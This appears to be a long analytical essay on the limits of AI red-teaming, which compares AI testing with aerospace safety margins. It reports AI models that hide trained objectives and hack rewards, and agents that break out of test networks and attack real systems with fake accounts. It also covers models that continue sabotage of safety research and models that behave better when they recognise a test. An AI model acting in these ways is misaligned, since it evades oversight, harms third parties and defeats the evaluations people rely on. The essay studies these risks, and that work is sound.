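A test that finds no failures is informative only if the testers would have noticed one. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. They then gave the same outputs to eight automated judges from those papers. For one attack on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the success rate was 1.9% with one judge, 7.7% with another, and 5.0% with a human annotator. Some of the disagreement came from errors, such as flagging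 a refusal because it mentioned bombs. Some came from different ideas of harm, such as whether an absurd fake news story counts, and some from the score researchers chose as the cutoff for success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that researchers should not compare success rates when studies define success differently.

If a judge detects only a share $d$ of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ apparently clean runs becomes about $3/(nd)$. One of the judges, a classifier from the HarmBench test suite, missed 21 of the 48 responses that the human annotator had marked as successful attacks. A judge with that miss rate would raise the limit after 10,000 runs from 3 to about 5 in 10,000. If a judge can't detect some kind of failure, apparently clean runs put no limit on how often that kind occurs.

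### Audits with planted faults

A more direct way to evaluate testers is to plant a known fault and see whether they find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) did this with a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train a model to score highly with a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings. The researchers trained Claude on invented documents describing 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as rating recipes higher for containing chocolate. They then rewarded Claude for exploiting 47 of the mistakes and found that it exploited the other five as well. Claude had apparently acquired a general objective of scoring highly with reward models, and the researchers also trained it to conceal that objective.

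Four teams audited the model without knowing any of this. The three teams with access to the training data discovered the objective, in 1.5, 10 and 31 researcher-hours. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, failed to find it after more than 70 researcher-hours and identified less than 15% of the related behaviours. The task may have been unrealistically easy for the successful teams. The invented documents made up one in 10,000 of the documents they could search, and an objective that arose by accident might leave no such documents to find.

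Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour went into four models with different training, making 56 models in all. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation.

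| Auditor and models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only, all models | 35.5% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Average across tools, hardest type of model | 22.2% |

The best tool used a second AI model to write many different passages for the target model to continue. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then trained especially strongly to hide it. Even with the best tool, the auditor missed the behaviour in 42% of investigations, despite knowing there was something to find.

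These results also show that some faults are much harder to find than others. Using only chat, the auditor found one behaviour, withholding information to protect animals, in 60 of 64 investigations. It rarely found another, in which the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Capture–recapture fails in this situation, because two such auditors would both find the easy behaviours and both miss the hard one. Changing the method helped far more than repeating the chat would have. A tool that led the model to write messages as if it were the user raised the success rate for the hard behaviour to 15 of 16 on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

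More information sometimes made the auditor worse. When it received summaries from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in prepared scenarios, it found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17, but found the animal-welfare behaviour in 37, down from 60. It questioned the model about a third as often and spent many of its questions on ideas from the summaries. People who work from a hazard list may well make the same mistake.

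Planted faults can also help estimate how many real faults remain. If testers find $s$ of $S$ planted faults and $u$ real ones, then

$$\text{total real faults} \approx u \times \frac{S}{s}.$$

Suppose testers find 10 of 20 planted faults and 15 real ones. The estimate is then 30 real faults, with 15 still to find. This works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, and nobody knows how hard the real ones are. If a team had found 12 real faults, a detection rate of 58% would imply about 21 in total, while 22.2% would imply about 54. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour is more diffuse. If so, even 54 would be too low.

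The method is more dependable for checking a specific safeguard. In the cybersecurity exercise, testers could secretly open a route to a simulated internet in 20 runs and count how often the supervisor notices. This would give them a detection rate for that fault, but not for others.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A model may behave well in thousands of tests and still cause harm when millions of people use it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put the same 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models 10,000 times each, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 attempts at each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of the requests. A model that refuses a request once may still have a small chance of complying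 the next time.

Repeating every request 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then reduced the weight of each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The original's rate is then about one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. But harmless-looking changes in wording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate rate for one request is a poor guide to the rate for a slightly different one.

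In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how bad the worst request would be in a much larger set than the one they tested. They measured the probability $p$ that each request would produce the unwanted behaviour, then transformed it to $-\log(-\log p)$. The largest transformed values rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they fitted a line to the ten largest and extended it. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten.

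A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer can still use the forecast to anticipate failures that have not yet occurred in testing. The forecast works only if later requests are of the same type as the tests. In the misuse experiments, the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers, whereas a determined person would.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) dealt with part of this problem by testing on real conversations. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations that users had allowed OpenAI to use, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. These conversations looked much less like tests to the models than ordinary evaluations did. The researchers then predicted how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared these predictions with its behaviour after release.

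Across several releases, they correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common in 84% of cases where the rate changed by at least half. For GPT-5.4, however, their predictions were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. Their worst error was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what the developers wanted. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real product, especially in how tools worked, and think better engineering could fix much of it.

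Unlike the other two forecasting methods, this one includes an automated search for misbehaviour that nobody has named. Williams and colleagues found that the search would have revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in 0.003% or more of ChatGPT traffic. By the rule of three, 100,000 independent conversations in which the search found nothing would support such a claim, provided the search could recognise the behaviour. At a billion conversations a day, a behaviour just under the 0.003% threshold could still occur nearly 30,000 times.

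Claude's break-ins occurred in about 0.004% of the test runs that Anthropic first reviewed, slightly above that threshold. But they happened in cybersecurity exercises, so no sample of ChatGPT conversations, however large, would contain anything like them.

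## Safety margins and learning from service

No sample of ordinary use will contain every failure, and aerospace engineers know that their analyses miss some too. NASA allows for these missed failures by leaving a safety margin between the calculated risk and the highest risk it will accept. Airlines and manufacturers keep looking for hazards after an aircraft enters service, and they change the aircraft's design or maintenance when something unexpected fails.

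### The Space Shuttle in hindsight

To work out how large a margin should be, Benjamin and colleagues compared early risk estimates with what engineers learned later. Their main case is the Space Shuttle. An earlier NASA study had used a risk model built after the Columbia accident to calculate how dangerous each launch had been. It estimated the probability of losing the crew on the first flight, in 1981, at about 1 in 12. Most other estimates over the years were far lower.

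| Date of estimate | Basis | Probability of losing the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 1983 | More use of failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house model, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | A similar, unpublished analysis | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full models after Columbia | 1 in 90 to 1 in 61 |

The Shuttle changed over the years, so 1 in 12 can fairly be compared only with the first two rows. The 1982 judgement was too low by a factor of 80 to 800, and the 1983 estimate by a factor of about three. Later estimates did not steadily improve. The 1998 figure was the most optimistic since 1982, and Columbia broke up five years later.

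Some of this gap came from poor estimating and some from missing knowledge. To isolate the missing knowledge, Benjamin and colleagues estimated the risk that a detailed analysis would have found if neither Shuttle accident had happened. They kept the hindsight model but gave much lower, present-day probabilities to the two causes the accidents had revealed, failure of a solid rocket motor and debris strikes during ascent. This lowered the estimated risk of the first flight to about 1 in 42. Before the 25th flight, on which Challenger broke up, the actual risk was about five times what such an analysis would have given, and before the 87th flight it was about three times.

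The factor of five could be wrong in either direction. The present-day probabilities describe a vehicle that NASA had already repaired, so a careful analyst in 1986 might have calculated higher ones, which would make the true factor smaller. But the hindsight model includes only the hazards known when NASA built the model. Hazards that never came to light are missing from both sides of the comparison, and including them would make the factor larger.

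The 1 in 12 estimate is also uncertain. If each of the 24 flights before Challenger's last had carried that risk, the chance of all of them returning safely would have been only about 12%. Either NASA was fairly lucky for five years or the hindsight estimate is somewhat too high, and we can't tell which from the record of one vehicle.

### How quickly new rockets improve

Rockets fail more often than crewed spacecraft, so they provide better statistics. Benjamin and colleagues looked at 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of them flew at least five times, and 21 of the 75 launches in those systems' first five flights failed (28%). About 7% of all 3,665 launches by the 19 systems failed.

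Risk also fell at a similar pace in the four programmes that the study examined more closely: the Shuttle, the American Atlas and Delta rockets, and the closely related Soviet Soyuz and Molniya. If $R_0$ is the risk at the start, the risk after $n$ flights was roughly

$$R(n) \approx R_0\,e^{-0.018n}.$$

The Shuttle's risk halved about every 40 flights. The Soviet rockets started more than five times as risky but improved at the same rate. Benjamin and colleagues attribute this to a shared policy of removing the cause of a failure as soon as it became apparent. This rate therefore depends on people fixing failures and on noticing them first, which is easy when a rocket doesn't reach orbit.

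Lessons from one vehicle can carry over to a new one. The first five flights of the Thor rocket all failed. Engineers developed Delta from Thor and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Delta failed on its first flight and then succeeded on the next 22, as NASA (2014) recounts in its *System Safety Handbook*.

Changes can also make a mature system more dangerous. In the 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the Shuttle's fuel tank to comply with a government directive. More foam came loose during launch, and the total risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%. NASA later added vent holes to the foam, which cut the risk by more than half. The Shuttle had flown more than 80 times before the change, but that experience did not protect it from the risks of applying the foam differently.

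### Choosing a margin

Benjamin and colleagues turned this history into a table of suggested margins, each expressed as a multiple of the known risk. A margin of 4 means that the unknown and underappreciated risks together are four times the known risk, so the total risk is five times the calculated figure.

| Margin | Total ÷ known risk | When it applies | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | All four programmes after 125 flights |
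| About 1 | 2 | A new system with familiar technology, little time pressure, open management, and safety ahead of cost and schedule | Delta |
| About 2 | 3 | Familiar technology, but moderate time pressure and cost and schedule at least as important as safety | Atlas |
| About 2 | 3 | New technology and significant time pressure, but open management and safety first | The Shuttle, if the improvements after Columbia had been in place from the start |
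| About 4 | 5 | New technology, significant time pressure, hierarchical management, and cost or schedule at least as important as safety | The Shuttle as it was |
| Up to 9 | 10 | Technology well beyond existing knowledge, extreme time pressure, very hierarchical management, and cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Soyuz and Molniya |

The published text describes Atlas as a design that "does involve" new technology, but the rest of the sentence makes sense only if a "not" is missing. The margin for Delta is cautious, whether deliberately or not, since the study found almost no gap between Delta's total risk and its known risk.

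Nuclear power provides some support for the margin of 4. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years with three core-melt accidents. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate of one per 20,000 that the first big American reactor study had predicted. Two of the accidents came within the first 4,000 reactor-years, which suggests a margin of ten for the early period. Both figures are rough because they rest on only three accidents.

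NASA divides the highest total risk it will accept by the factor in the table's second column. If it will accept a 1% chance of losing a vehicle and the factor is five, the calculated risk must be no more than 0.2%. The handbook describes the margin as a best estimate, whereas NASA's margins for spacecraft mass are meant to be large enough to give high confidence. A vehicle that just meets the requirement could therefore easily exceed the accepted risk.

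NASA still teaches this approach. In the *NASA Risk Management Handbook*, Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues (2024) write that judging risk only from identified scenarios is "systematically non-conservative". They suggest watching for conditions that have accompanied missed risks in the past, such as complexity, novelty and schedule pressure. Managers can use these conditions to recognize that a project may be at risk even when nobody can describe a specific accident that might happen.

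*The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) also sensibly divides the safety argument between two organisations. The system's provider has to show that the known risks are within the limit, and the organisation above it has to show that the limit leaves enough room for unknown risks. The provider therefore doesn't choose its own margin.

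### Can the factor move from rockets to AI?

In the illustrative fault tree for the cybersecurity test, the team first calculated a risk of 1 in 1,000, but the true risk was about 1 in 150. A factor of five would have raised the team's estimate to 1 in 200, much closer to the true risk.

But suppose the team then seals the test network. Its fault tree no longer contains a route to a real computer, so the calculated risk is zero, and multiplying it by five still gives zero. The true risk is still 1 in 200, and comes entirely from the tool interface's own internet connection.

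A multiplier works only if the unknown risks shrink along with the known ones. Benjamin and colleagues think this often happens, because many repairs protect against more than the accident that prompted them. After Columbia, for example, crews inspected the Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, and these inspections could also reveal damage from orbital debris. Benjamin and colleagues accept that a narrow repair has no such benefit. Training a model to refuse one jailbreak is a narrow repair, while disconnecting every test machine from the internet, including the server that runs the tools, is a much broader one.

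The conditions in the lower rows of the table are recognisable in frontier AI. The technology is new, developers scale it up faster than they come to understand it, and they compete on release dates. These conditions are a good reason to expect large missed risks, but they don't show how large. Benjamin and colleagues say their margins apply only when the known risk comes from a full analysis and is consistent with experience of similar systems. No AI developer can meet that condition yet. In the cybersecurity test, changing the agent's instructions alone changed the result of one step in the calculation by a factor of 30.

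A ratio based on rocket explosions is also very weak evidence of how many jailbreaks a red team has missed, because jailbreaks are deliberate attacks. Dezfuli and Guarro's handbook treats hostile acts separately from accidents because the likelihood of a hostile act can change quickly with circumstances such as politics. It recommends assuming that an attack happens and estimating the chance that it succeeds.

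The study's reasoning is more useful to AI developers than its numbers. Benjamin and colleagues point out that leaving out the margin amounts to assuming that the missed risks are small compared with the known ones. A developer that publishes a calculated risk with no margin has made that assumption and should have to defend it, preferably to someone outside the company.

### An engine mount and a battery

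A safety margin allows for missed hazards without identifying them. Airlines and manufacturers can find those hazards by studying what goes wrong in service, but only if they interpret the evidence correctly.

In November 2025, a UPS MD-11 cargo plane lost its left engine and the pylon that held it to the wing while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed three pilots and 12 people on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, has focused on the mount at the back of the pylon, which FlightGlobal describes as a bearing held between two metal lugs.

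Bearings of this type had broken before. Cargo Facts reported from the investigative hearing that in 2008 Boeing sent operators a service letter about fractures in the bearing, and in 2011 revised it to add a redesigned part. According to the NTSB, Boeing had concluded that a failed bearing "would not result in a safety of flight condition". But the broken bearings were damaging the lugs. The 2011 revision did not mention this damage, Aviation Week reported, and UPS relied on Boeing's assessment. The investigators have since found ten more bearing failures in service.

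Boeing had recommended detailed inspections, but UPS never required them. Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*, reported that Boeing and FAA officials admitted they had not realised that a failed bearing could lead to the lugs breaking. The NTSB did not expect to publish its final report before late 2026 or early 2027, so the official cause may still change.

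This risk was underappreciated because the failure mode was documented for 17 years with the wrong effect listed. The correct effect may once have been known and later forgotten. Jeff Guzzetti, a former investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a 1980 bulletin from McDonnell Douglas, which designed the plane, had described the same kind of bearing failure as a "safety of flight condition".

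Service experience with the Boeing 787's lithium-ion battery contradicted a calculated probability. In January 2013, a battery caught fire on a parked Japan Airlines 787 in Boston. Nine days later, a battery on an All Nippon Airways 787 overheated in flight, and the crew made an emergency landing. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, so the observed rate was at least 200 times the estimate. Two events can't establish the true rate, but if Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of even one event so early would have been about 1 in 100.

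In its 2014 report, the NTSB traced the Boston fire to a short circuit inside one cell, which overheated and set off neighbouring cells. Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the others or start a fire, and the FAA had not caught the mistake. No margin in NASA's table would have covered an error this large, although those margins apply to the risk of a whole system rather than one part.

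The FAA grounded the American 787s, and regulators elsewhere did the same. Boeing put more insulation between the cells and enclosed the battery in a steel box that vents smoke outside the plane. The 787 returned to service that spring. Nobody had established why the cells had short-circuited, but the box protects the plane from a battery fire whatever its cause.

### Downer's argument

The sociologist John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that most of airliners' reliability comes from service experience. In his view, engineers can't prove in advance that a design is as reliable as the rules demand, because testing for rare failures has limits and both tests and models depend on judgements about which conditions matter. Yet airliners turn out to be extraordinarily reliable.

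Downer argues that airliners are reliable because manufacturers change their designs slowly. A new airliner shares much of its design with earlier ones, which have flown many millions of hours and whose failures investigators have studied in detail. Engineers therefore know from experience how most of the design behaves. On this view, a certification analysis organises what the industry has already learned, but it could not produce the same reliability for an unfamiliar machine. So Downer is sceptical of similar reliability claims about nuclear reactors, which are fewer, differ more from each other and provide far fewer accidents to learn from.

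The FAA relies on service records to justify its one-in-a-billion figure, which fits this argument fairly well. The 787's lithium-ion battery also fits, since earlier airliners used different types of battery.

Hazard analysis helps make learning from service possible. The FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures requires designers to provide backups, so when a part fails in an unexpected way, the plane usually lands, and investigators can examine the part and interview the crew. Without those backups, many of the failures the industry has learned from would have been fatal crashes. Engineers also need analysis to interpret what happens in service. MD-11 operators had evidence of fractured bearings for years but did not act on it because of a mistaken judgement about the effects.

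Downer could accept most of this. His argument implies only that analysis can't replace a long service record for a stable design, not that analysis is useless. AI developers might adopt aerospace's worksheets and diagrams in a few months and expect the same reliability, but they would still lack the decades of service behind those documents.

### Releasing models in stages

AI developers can learn from experience through staged release, in which they give a model to a small group first and expand access if nothing goes badly wrong. OpenAI used a staged release in 2019 for GPT-2, an early language model, releasing four versions of increasing size between February and November. It monitored for misuse throughout and reported no strong evidence of it before releasing the largest version. In 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI began requiring a review before a model moves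 from research to use by its staff, and again before release.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model causes a certain harm in one of every 100,000 conversations. If staff hold 10,000 conversations with it, they have about a 10% chance of seeing the harm. A limited release with a million conversations would produce about ten cases, while a billion conversations a day would produce about 10,000 daily. If the developer catches the problem during the limited release, it avoids nearly all of the harm.

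Staged release works best for failures that are fairly common, easy to recognise and tolerable in small numbers. The early users also have to resemble the later ones. A patient attacker can wait for the full release, and some harms may appear only when many people or agents use the model at once.

The Claude break-ins show another limit, because they happened during testing. A developer that treats the public launch as the first stage has already let the model act before then, sometimes with an internet connection nobody knew about.

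### Monitoring and incident reports

How quickly people learn from failures depends on monitoring. The failures that engineers learned from to make rockets safer were obvious within minutes, but Anthropic took months to notice the earliest break-ins. During those months, further test runs increased the exposure without teaching anyone anything. Whether a model has become safer therefore depends on how many failures people have noticed, understood and fixed. Rockets became safer after 40 flights, but we can't assume that a model will become safer after some number of runs.

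The lessons spread quickly after Anthropic published the incidents. By September, Pan and colleagues had included the failure in their general list for other developers. The EU's code of practice also requires companies that sign it to track and report serious incidents.

Aviation collects reports of minor mistakes as well as accidents. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots, controllers and others can report errors and near misses, including their own, with some protection from penalties. AI companies could use a similar system. An engineer who briefly leaves a test network open may have no reason to tell anyone if the AI agent being tested never uses the connection, but a report of the mistake could warn other developers.

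### OpenAI's pause

From 20 September to 1 October 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

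These repairs are fairly broad and, like the 787's steel box, should help even if the next model tries to get out by a different route. But OpenAI hasn't reported a measured drop in risk, and outsiders can't tell from its description how often the containment would fail. The company's models had already broken out of a test environment in July, and in August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. The September event suggests that the earlier lessons had not reached every part of its research.

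The closest equivalent in aviation to OpenAI's research pause is grounding a fleet. After an American Airlines DC-10 lost an engine and crashed in 1979, regulators grounded 274 of the aircraft worldwide, and let them fly again after the NTSB blamed damage from improper use of a forklift during maintenance. A grounding applies to every operator of the aircraft, and a regulator decides when it ends. OpenAI, by contrast, chose when to stop and when to resume, its competitors could carry on, and the pause didn't cover models already in use. A voluntary pause still gives engineers time to fix problems before the next run, but its value depends on what they change and whether anyone independent checks the result.

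### Models that last only months

The Shuttle flew for 30 years, and some airliners stay in service longer. AI developers may replace a model within months, before its rare failures have had time to appear. On a strict reading of NASA's table, each new model would start again with a large margin, because the old model's record doesn't come from "the same or equivalent" system.

Some lessons from one model still apply to the next. A sealed network protects against a new model as well as the old one, and developers can run old attacks and incident scenarios on every new version. Successive models may also behave alike. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues could not predict behavior better overall than by assuming that it had not changed since the previous model.

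Delta is an encouraging comparison but not a close one, because its engineers could see which parts of Thor had failed, replace them and keep the rest. AI developers can't extract the reliable parts of an old model and build a new one around them. Further training to fix one behaviour may alter others, much as the new foam process did on the Shuttle. An earlier model's record can help developers decide what to test, but it is weak evidence that the new model no longer needs a margin. The case for reducing the margin is strongest for the parts that stay the same between models, such as the network, the monitoring and the procedures for stopping a run.

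### Failures too costly to learn from

Every method of learning from service requires something to go wrong first. The Shuttle programme learned about its O-rings and its foam from accidents that killed 14 astronauts. A society may accept that aviation learns partly from crashes, because each crash does limited harm and the industry can repair the cause before the next one. It could not reasonably accept learning the same way from AI-assisted pandemics or models that permanently escaped human control, even if the risk halved over 40 such events.

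The usual way to deal with unknown failures is to learn from milder events. Bearings had fractured before the MD-11 crash, and models had recklessly searched for passwords before the Claude break-ins. The break-ins were also much less harmful than they could have been. If milder forms of severe failures usually appear first, developers can study them and act before anything irreversible happens.

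However, people had seen the early signs in both cases and underestimated them. A developer could guard against this by asking, for each minor incident, what the same behaviour would do with better tools, more access or a more capable model. In the example system, an agent that scans one unassigned machine on a sealed network has caused no harm, but the testers should still treat the scan as a possible break-in had the network been open, and investigate it before they run the agent again.

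Milder events may not always precede a serious failure. A model that could recognise its tests might behave well throughout them, and a person planning a biological attack has strong reason to avoid attention beforehand. For failures like these, developers have to rely on safeguards put in place before the first incident, without a service record to show whether they are strong enough.

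## What a red-team campaign with no new findings shows

Suppose the testers of the cybersecurity exercise have finished their plan. They have run a charter for each of the 40 hazards on their list and spent 30 tester-days on open exploration, and they have found nothing serious that the list lacked. Their manager now wants to report that few serious failure modes remain. That conclusion needs five premises:

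1. The method examined everything in its description of the system, such as every pairing in the worksheet.
2. The description contains everything that matters.
3. The testers tried each listed hazard hard enough for it to show itself.
4. Open exploration would probably have found a serious failure mode that was not on the list.
5. The agent behaves in tests as it does in use.

A complete worksheet supports the first premise well, but the conclusion depends much more on how likely the campaign was to find a failure, and a worksheet doesn't provide that probability.

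### How much a clean result should reassure anyone

If 300 of 1,000 agents like this one have a serious failure mode that is missing from the team's list, and the campaign finds such a failure mode half the time, it catches 150 of them. The other 150 pass along with the 700 agents that don't have one, so about 18% of the 850 agents with clean results have a serious failure mode.

In general, let $p$ be the chance, before the campaign, that a serious unlisted failure mode exists, and let $d$ be the chance that the campaign would find it if it did. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that one exists after a clean result is

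$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

Here is the result for an illustrative starting chance of 30%:

| Chance that the campaign would find the failure mode | Chance that one exists after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |

If a campaign would find the problem only one time in ten, finding nothing is very weak evidence that the problem is absent. To get the remaining chance of the problem down to 5%, the team would need a detection rate of about 88%. In the AuditBench experiments, an AI auditor with its best tool found planted behaviours 58% of the time, a rate that would leave about a 15% chance that the problem exists.

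The formula does not include the number of hazards on the list. A thorough list may reduce $p$ by leaving fewer failure modes unlisted, but nobody has measured by how much. The starting chance is also a matter of judgement. A sceptic who started at 70% would still be at 54% after a clean campaign with a 50% detection rate, so the same result could satisfy the manager but not the sceptic.

Repeating the campaign helps only if the second one can find failures the first one missed. A second team with the same detection rate would lower the 18% to about 10% if its blind spots were independent of the first team's, but would leave it at 18% if they were identical.

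### The list and the tests

The premise that everything was examined is the easiest to check, because a reviewer can read the entries. The main objection is that an analyst can fill in a row without thinking hard about it, or leave it blank without saying why. A second analyst can redo a sample of rows to estimate how often this happened.

Showing that the description contains everything that matters is much harder. Each method works from a list of parts, events or controllers that people drew up, and in the example none of those lists included the tool interface's own internet connection. A defender could reply that every description leaves something out, including those for airliners, and that this is acceptable if the omissions are harmless. Aircraft makers can use the service records of similar designs as evidence that their omissions are harmless, but AI developers mostly can't.

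Even for a listed hazard, a clean result may depend on which test was run. GPT-6 Astra launched no substantial attacks in OpenAI's test with planted targets, where GPT-5.6 Sol often did. But the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the institute's simulated hacking exercises. The two tests put the models in different situations, so both results can be right, but a developer that had only OpenAI's result might have crossed the hazard off its list.

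The results of UK AISI's tests for sabotage of AI safety research also depended on the set-up. No model sabotaged the research unprompted. When the testers gave the models work in which sabotage had already begun, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. Testers can make this premise more credible by trying each severe hazard in several quite different settings, with enough runs in each to catch a rare behaviour.

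A recent case contradicts the premise about open exploration. Anthropic's pre-launch tests of Claude Mythos 5 did not reveal that it would attack strangers' systems, yet the behaviour was common in the right conditions. In July, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times across several models with internet access. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did this in 9 of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real developer's software project and used fake accounts to press for its approval.

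The best defence of open exploration is a detection rate measured with planted faults, which would let the manager put a number on $d$.

### Whether the agent behaves the same outside tests

An engineer testing a bearing has to reproduce the load, heat and vibration of flight. If she gets those right, the bearing wears in the laboratory as it would on a wing. But a language model responds to everything in its input, including signs that the situation is a test. The testers may not know which signs matter, so they can't be sure they have removed them.

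*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like real use. In its illustrative example, a developer allows a model to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims, in at most 10% of cases. The model schemes in 5% of tests, which is within the limit. But if it schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in real use, its rate in use is 25%.

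A model's average misbehavior rate across tests and real use can't show whether it behaves differently in the two. One model might misbehave in every test and never in use, while another misbehaves half the time in both. If tests and use are weighted equally, both models average 50%. A red-team campaign usually provides even less information, because all of its runs are tests.

#### Can models tell?

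*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested from each company scored higher than its older ones, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

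This measures what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat it as an upper limit on how often the models would notice unprompted, but that assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

There is also evidence that models notice tests without being asked about them. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested more often as training went on, rising from 20% to 80% of cases. An April 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, says that Mythos Preview seemed more aware of tests than Opus 4.6.

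*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that counting such remarks gives only a lower limit, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic has a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the tool found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

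#### Does it change what they do?

The evidence is mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a model acted covertly more often when its reasoning about being tested was removed and less often when such reasoning was added. When Anthropic altered Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress this awareness, the model sometimes became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

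*SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control simulated robots, shows how hard it is to tell whether a model behaves more safely because it suspects a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The model could be behaving better because it thinks it is being tested, but it may also suspect a test more often when the danger is obvious, and it might refuse those tasks anyway. In one episode it reasoned that it was in a simulated test where refusing might be correct, guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of test awareness on outcomes.

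A model that recognises a test may also behave worse, because it treats the situation as unreal. That may explain some of Claude Opus 5's attacks in Anthropic's rebuilt version of the break-ins. A developer can tolerate this error because it makes the test exaggerate the danger. The manager's clean result could come from the opposite error, in which the agent behaves well because it recognises the test.

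On 23 October 2026, Anthropic and UK AISI published separate analyses of the July incident. XenoSpectrum reports that both found far less of the behaviour in newer models than in Mythos 5. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, while UK AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the evaluation. An improvement from training should carry over to real use, but caution prompted by the test may not. The lower rate fits both explanations, so more runs of the same test would not distinguish between them.

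#### What a hidden failure does to the calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that the 30% starting chance consists of a 20% chance of a failure mode that would appear in tests and a 10% chance of one that the agent shows only outside tests. If a campaign would find the first kind half the time and the second kind never, a clean result lowers the total chance to 22%, rather than the 18% it would reach if the campaign could find both kinds half the time.

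If the team kept testing until it would certainly have found the visible kind, the chance would fall to 12.5% and stay there:

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.70} = 0.125.$$

Further testing of the same sort would add nothing, however many runs the team did. The remaining worry would be entirely about hidden failures.

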